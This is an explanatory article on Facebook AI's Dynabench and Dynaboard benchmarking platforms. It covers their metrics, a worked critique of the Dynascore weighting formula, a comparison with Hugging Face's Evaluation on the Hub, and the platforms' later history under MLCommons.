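Facebook AI launched Dynabench in September 2020, according to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020). On Dynabench, people write examples they hope a current model will get wrong and another person will get right. The model answers immediately, and other people check the examples it got wrong. Kiela's example for a live demonstration in 2022 was "I was served rather the opposite of haute cuisine", a complaint with no plainly negative word. Each new round uses stronger models, so the test data keep getting harder, unlike the data in a static benchmark.

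Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, reported confirmed model errors on 33% to 44% of the examples in four tasks: sentiment, hate speech, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They acknowledged that examples written to fool a model may not resemble ordinary language. Such examples also cost more, at about $1.00 for an inference example against $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier datasets. Results are also hard to compare when a benchmark keeps changing, because nobody has tested last year's models on this year's data. They planned to address this by having developers upload their models, which Dynaboard made possible in May 2021.

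### What Dynaboard did with a model

To submit a model to Dynaboard, a developer first wrote a handler, a short program that passed each test item to the model and returned the prediction in a set format (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). This took about ten lines of code for a typical sentiment model. A command-line tool then tested and uploaded the package. Dynaboard ran every model on the same data and the same virtual hardware, one example at a time, using ordinary processors rather than graphics chips. It ran all of a task's tests on the same copy of the model, so a developer could not report only the flattering results.

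Keeping the model has a large advantage over keeping only its predictions. Suppose a developer submits predictions for 1,000 reviews, and a year later researchers release a harder set. The old predictions don't cover the new reviews, and the developer may no longer have the model. A service that kept the model can run it on the new set. Some new metrics also require the model. Anyone can compute a new translation metric from saved translations, but a tester has to run the model on misspelled text to measure how typing errors affect it.

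Two older platforms, CodaLab and EvalAI, also accepted uploaded models. Ma and colleagues argue that automatically testing those models on a new dataset or with a new metric was not straightforward, and that measuring their speed and memory use on standard hardware would have been difficult.

### Five measures, and doubts about one of them

Dynaboard measured performance with each task's main metric, which was F1 in the published results. Throughput was the number of examples the model processed per second, and memory was the average number of gigabytes it used. Robustness was the share of predictions that stayed the same after a program added typing errors and similar noise to the text. Facebook AI's launch post, *Dynaboard* (2021), gives the example of a "baaaad restuarant", which a good model should still recognize as bad.

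The fairness test worked similarly. A program swapped gendered words, such as "sister" and "brother", and replaced first names with names more common in another ethnic group, such as "James" with "Jamal". A model scored higher if its predictions stayed the same.

But some swaps change the meaning. Ma and colleagues found that "Mothers should nurse at night" had become "Fathers should nurse at night", which may change the right answer. They found three such faults in 122 sentences, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The five large language models they tested on sentiment scored within one point of each other on fairness, so faulty swaps could easily change their ranking. Facebook AI also pointed out that a program that always replaces "his" with "her" will turn "this cat is his" into the ungrammatical "this cat is her".

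In hate speech, the swaps produced attacks on groups that the training data left out, such as men and white people, so the test may exaggerate how sensitive those models are to a change of group. Both the paper and the launch post mention replacing "he" with "they", but Ma and colleagues write later in the paper that they dropped gender-neutral swaps because too many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical.

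They hesitated to include fairness because a weak metric might give people false confidence, but decided that an imperfect metric was better than none. They sensibly advise that a low score means a model has room for improvement, but a high score does not establish that it is fair.

### The Dynascore

Dynaboard ranked models by a weighted total called the Dynascore. Gigabytes and percentages cannot be added, so Ma and colleagues converted every metric into points of performance. They borrowed the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is how much of one good a consumer would give up for one more unit of another while staying equally satisfied. In the Dynascore, it is how much memory, for example, a user would give up for one more point of performance.

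Ma and colleagues had no direct data on what users would give up. They estimated the rate from the models on the leaderboard, starting from the assumption that all of them are equally useful overall, so that a model with lower performance must make up for it elsewhere. They sorted the models by performance, compared each model xᵢ with the next one down, and averaged the results to get the average marginal rate of substitution, or AMRS, for each metric M:

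AMRS(M) = average of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |perf(xᵢ) − perf(xᵢ₊₁)|

The Dynascore divides each metric by its rate, multiplies it by a weight w and adds up the results:

Dynascore(x) = Σ w(M) × M(x) / AMRS(M)

Performance needs no conversion. By default it has half the weight, and the other metrics share the rest equally. Higher numbers have to be better on every metric, so memory used is replaced by memory saved, which is a fixed maximum minus the memory used. Ma and colleagues give this maximum as 16 GB, but one of their models used 25.3 GB, and their published scores fit a maximum of about 32 GB better.

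An invented example with only two metrics, accuracy and memory saved, shows how the score behaves. Each has half the weight.

| Model | Accuracy | Memory saved | Score among A, B and C | Score after D arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 GB | 50 | 42.5 |
| B | 78 | 11 GB | 50 | 41.75 |
| C | 74 | 13 GB | 50 | 40.25 |
| D | 73 | 8 GB | – | 38.5 |

Models A and B differ by 1 GB and two points of accuracy, a rate of 0.5 GB per point. B and C differ by 2 GB and four points, which is the same rate. Each gigabyte therefore counts as two points, and model A scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (10 / 0.5) = 50. B and C also score 50.

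Then someone uploads D. The rate between C and D is 5 / 1 = 5, so the average becomes (0.5 + 0.5 + 5) / 3 = 2. A gigabyte is now worth only half a point, and A ranks first. D is worse than every other model on both metrics, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The formula treats the 5 GB between C and D as a trade for one point of accuracy, although C is better on both metrics. In principle, a developer could upload a bad model to improve the rank of a good one.

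Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as new models are added. They ask anyone who quotes a Dynascore to give at least the dataset, the weights and the date.

### What the total adds to accuracy

The published sentiment results include five large language models, FastText (a much simpler and faster text classifier), and a majority baseline, which always gives the most common label in the training data.

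| Model | F1 | Examples per second | Memory used (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 8.95 | 4.14 | 93.87 | 77.81 | 70.11 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 7.12 | 9.06 | 93.44 | 77.99 | 69.32 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 10.24 | 2.04 | 93.34 | 78.44 | 68.73 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 8.83 | 6.04 | 93.49 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
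| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 35.14 | 1.07 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

The baseline is useless as a classifier, but it beats FastText on Dynascore. It scores 100 on fairness and robustness because changing the text never changes its answer. The formula, applied to the rounded figures in the table, gives FastText 8.7 points of Dynascore for its 17-point lead in F1. It gives the baseline 5.0 points for its advantage in fairness, 3.9 for robustness and 0.3 for speed and memory, which puts the baseline about half a point ahead. Stable predictions are only valuable if the model is right reasonably often, but a weighted sum adds points for stability regardless of accuracy.

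Speed and memory hardly matter under the default weights. T5 uses 4.3 GB more than DeBERTa, which lowers its score by only 0.2 points. This is mainly because RoBERTa and T5 differ by 0.54 points in F1 and 4.92 GB in memory, a rate of 9.1 GB per point. The average rate over all six pairs of models is 2.4 GB per point, and without that pair it would be 1.1. Two models that nearly tie on performance can thus make memory count for almost nothing in the score. Ma and colleagues exclude only extremely small gaps in performance, but they accept that one could argue for a higher threshold, since many test sets are too small for even a 0.1-point gain to be statistically significant.

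The default total therefore adds little to a ranking by F1. Across all four tasks and 29 entries, the two rankings differ only in the baseline's lead over FastText and on hate speech, where BERT ranks above T5 by the default total although T5's F1 is 0.01 points higher. T5 ranks lower on Dynaboard than on SuperGLUE, an older set of language tests, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its low speed and high memory use. But on the other three tasks, T5 has the same rank by F1 alone.

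Users could change the weights, and the ranking updated as they did so. When Ma and colleagues divided the weight among performance, throughput and memory, FastText rose from last place to third with a score of 30.54, behind DeBERTa (31.10) and RoBERTa (30.80). FastText is over four times as fast as DeBERTa, but its F1 is 23 points lower. Whether the extra speed makes up for the lower F1 depends on the application, and the total scores, which are about half a point apart, don't show this tradeoff.

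Ma and colleagues had in mind users such as an engineer looking for the fastest and smallest model with 80% accuracy. No set of weights can express that requirement, because in a weighted sum enough speed will make up for any loss of accuracy. The engineer would do better to discard every model below 80% and compare the rest on speed and memory, which Dynaboard's separate columns made easy. The columns seem more useful than the Dynascore, which is the weighted total. But the usual alternative to the Dynascore, averaging z-scores (how many standard deviations each result is from the mean), is worse. It put T5 below the trivial baseline on three of the four tasks.

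### Dynaboard and Evaluation on the Hub compared

| | Dynaboard | Evaluation on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the model | Facebook AI | Hugging Face |
| Hardware | The same virtual hardware for every model | Not specified by von Werra and colleagues |
| Eligible models | Models uploaded with a handler for the task | Compatible models already on the Hub |
| Eligible datasets | Those chosen by each task's owners | Hub datasets for the supported kinds of task |
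| Control of publication | Task owners chose the tests that counted, and developers could not pick among them | The model's owner accepted or closed each score |
| Combination of metrics | Dynascore with adjustable weights | None |
| New adversarial data | Collected through Dynabench | Not collected |

Both services ran the models centrally, but Hugging Face's was far easier to use. Dynaboard began with four tasks. From September 2021 people could request new ones, and once a request was approved, the task's owner chose the datasets (Facebook AI, 2021). *Dynatask*, a 2022 paper by Thrush, Kiela and others, presented a library that made such tasks easier to set up. The Hub already held the models and datasets, so a user could test someone else's model without a handler or the developer's help.

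Hugging Face gave up some control in return. Model owners could keep bad scores off the leaderboard, which Dynaboard's fixed set of tests was meant to prevent. The Evaluator reports speed, but not on standard hardware, and it does not report memory use. Evaluation on the Hub also did not routinely test fairness and robustness. The Dynascore was probably no great loss, given its faults, but users choosing a model for a small device would have missed Dynaboard's columns for speed and memory on identical hardware.

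In his 2022 talk, Kiela listed the Hugging Face tools and Dynabench as two solutions, with Dynabench addressing saturation. He did not present the tools as a replacement for Dynabench. He also reported progress in collecting adversarial data more efficiently. When a language model helped people write the questions and suggested answers, the share of confirmed model errors rose from 0.63% with ordinary collection to 6.08%, and the time per example fell by about a fifth.

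### What became of Dynabench and Dynaboard

Dynabench has outlasted Evaluation on the Hub. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, took over its development from Facebook, apparently in mid-2022. By then the platform had over 1,800 registered users, who had contributed more than 500,000 examples. A notice on Facebook Research's *dynabench* repository directs contributors to the MLCommons version.

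In 2023 the platform hosted the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of contests in choosing and cleaning data, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*. MLCommons later merged the two projects into one working group. In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still described Dynabench as the group's platform and set a target of three new tasks a year. It also said the group still had to find a "sustainable funding model". The page does not mention Dynaboard or the Dynascore, and it is unclear whether the original leaderboards still accept models.

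Dynabench has also lost one source of annotators. Task owners could recruit people through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, which Amazon scheduled to close on 30 September 2026.

At least one regular user of Dynabench has moved to Hugging Face: BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on relatively little text. Its first round, in 2023, took all its entries through Dynabench. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) notes that users could set their own task weights to get a different total, much as they could with the Dynascore. By the third round, the contest offered an optional Hugging Face leaderboard instead (*BabyLM Turns 3*, 2025), and the fourth round made it compulsory (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Entrants upload their model's predictions, the practice Dynaboard was designed to replace, but they must also link to the model, so other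 people can still run new tests on it.
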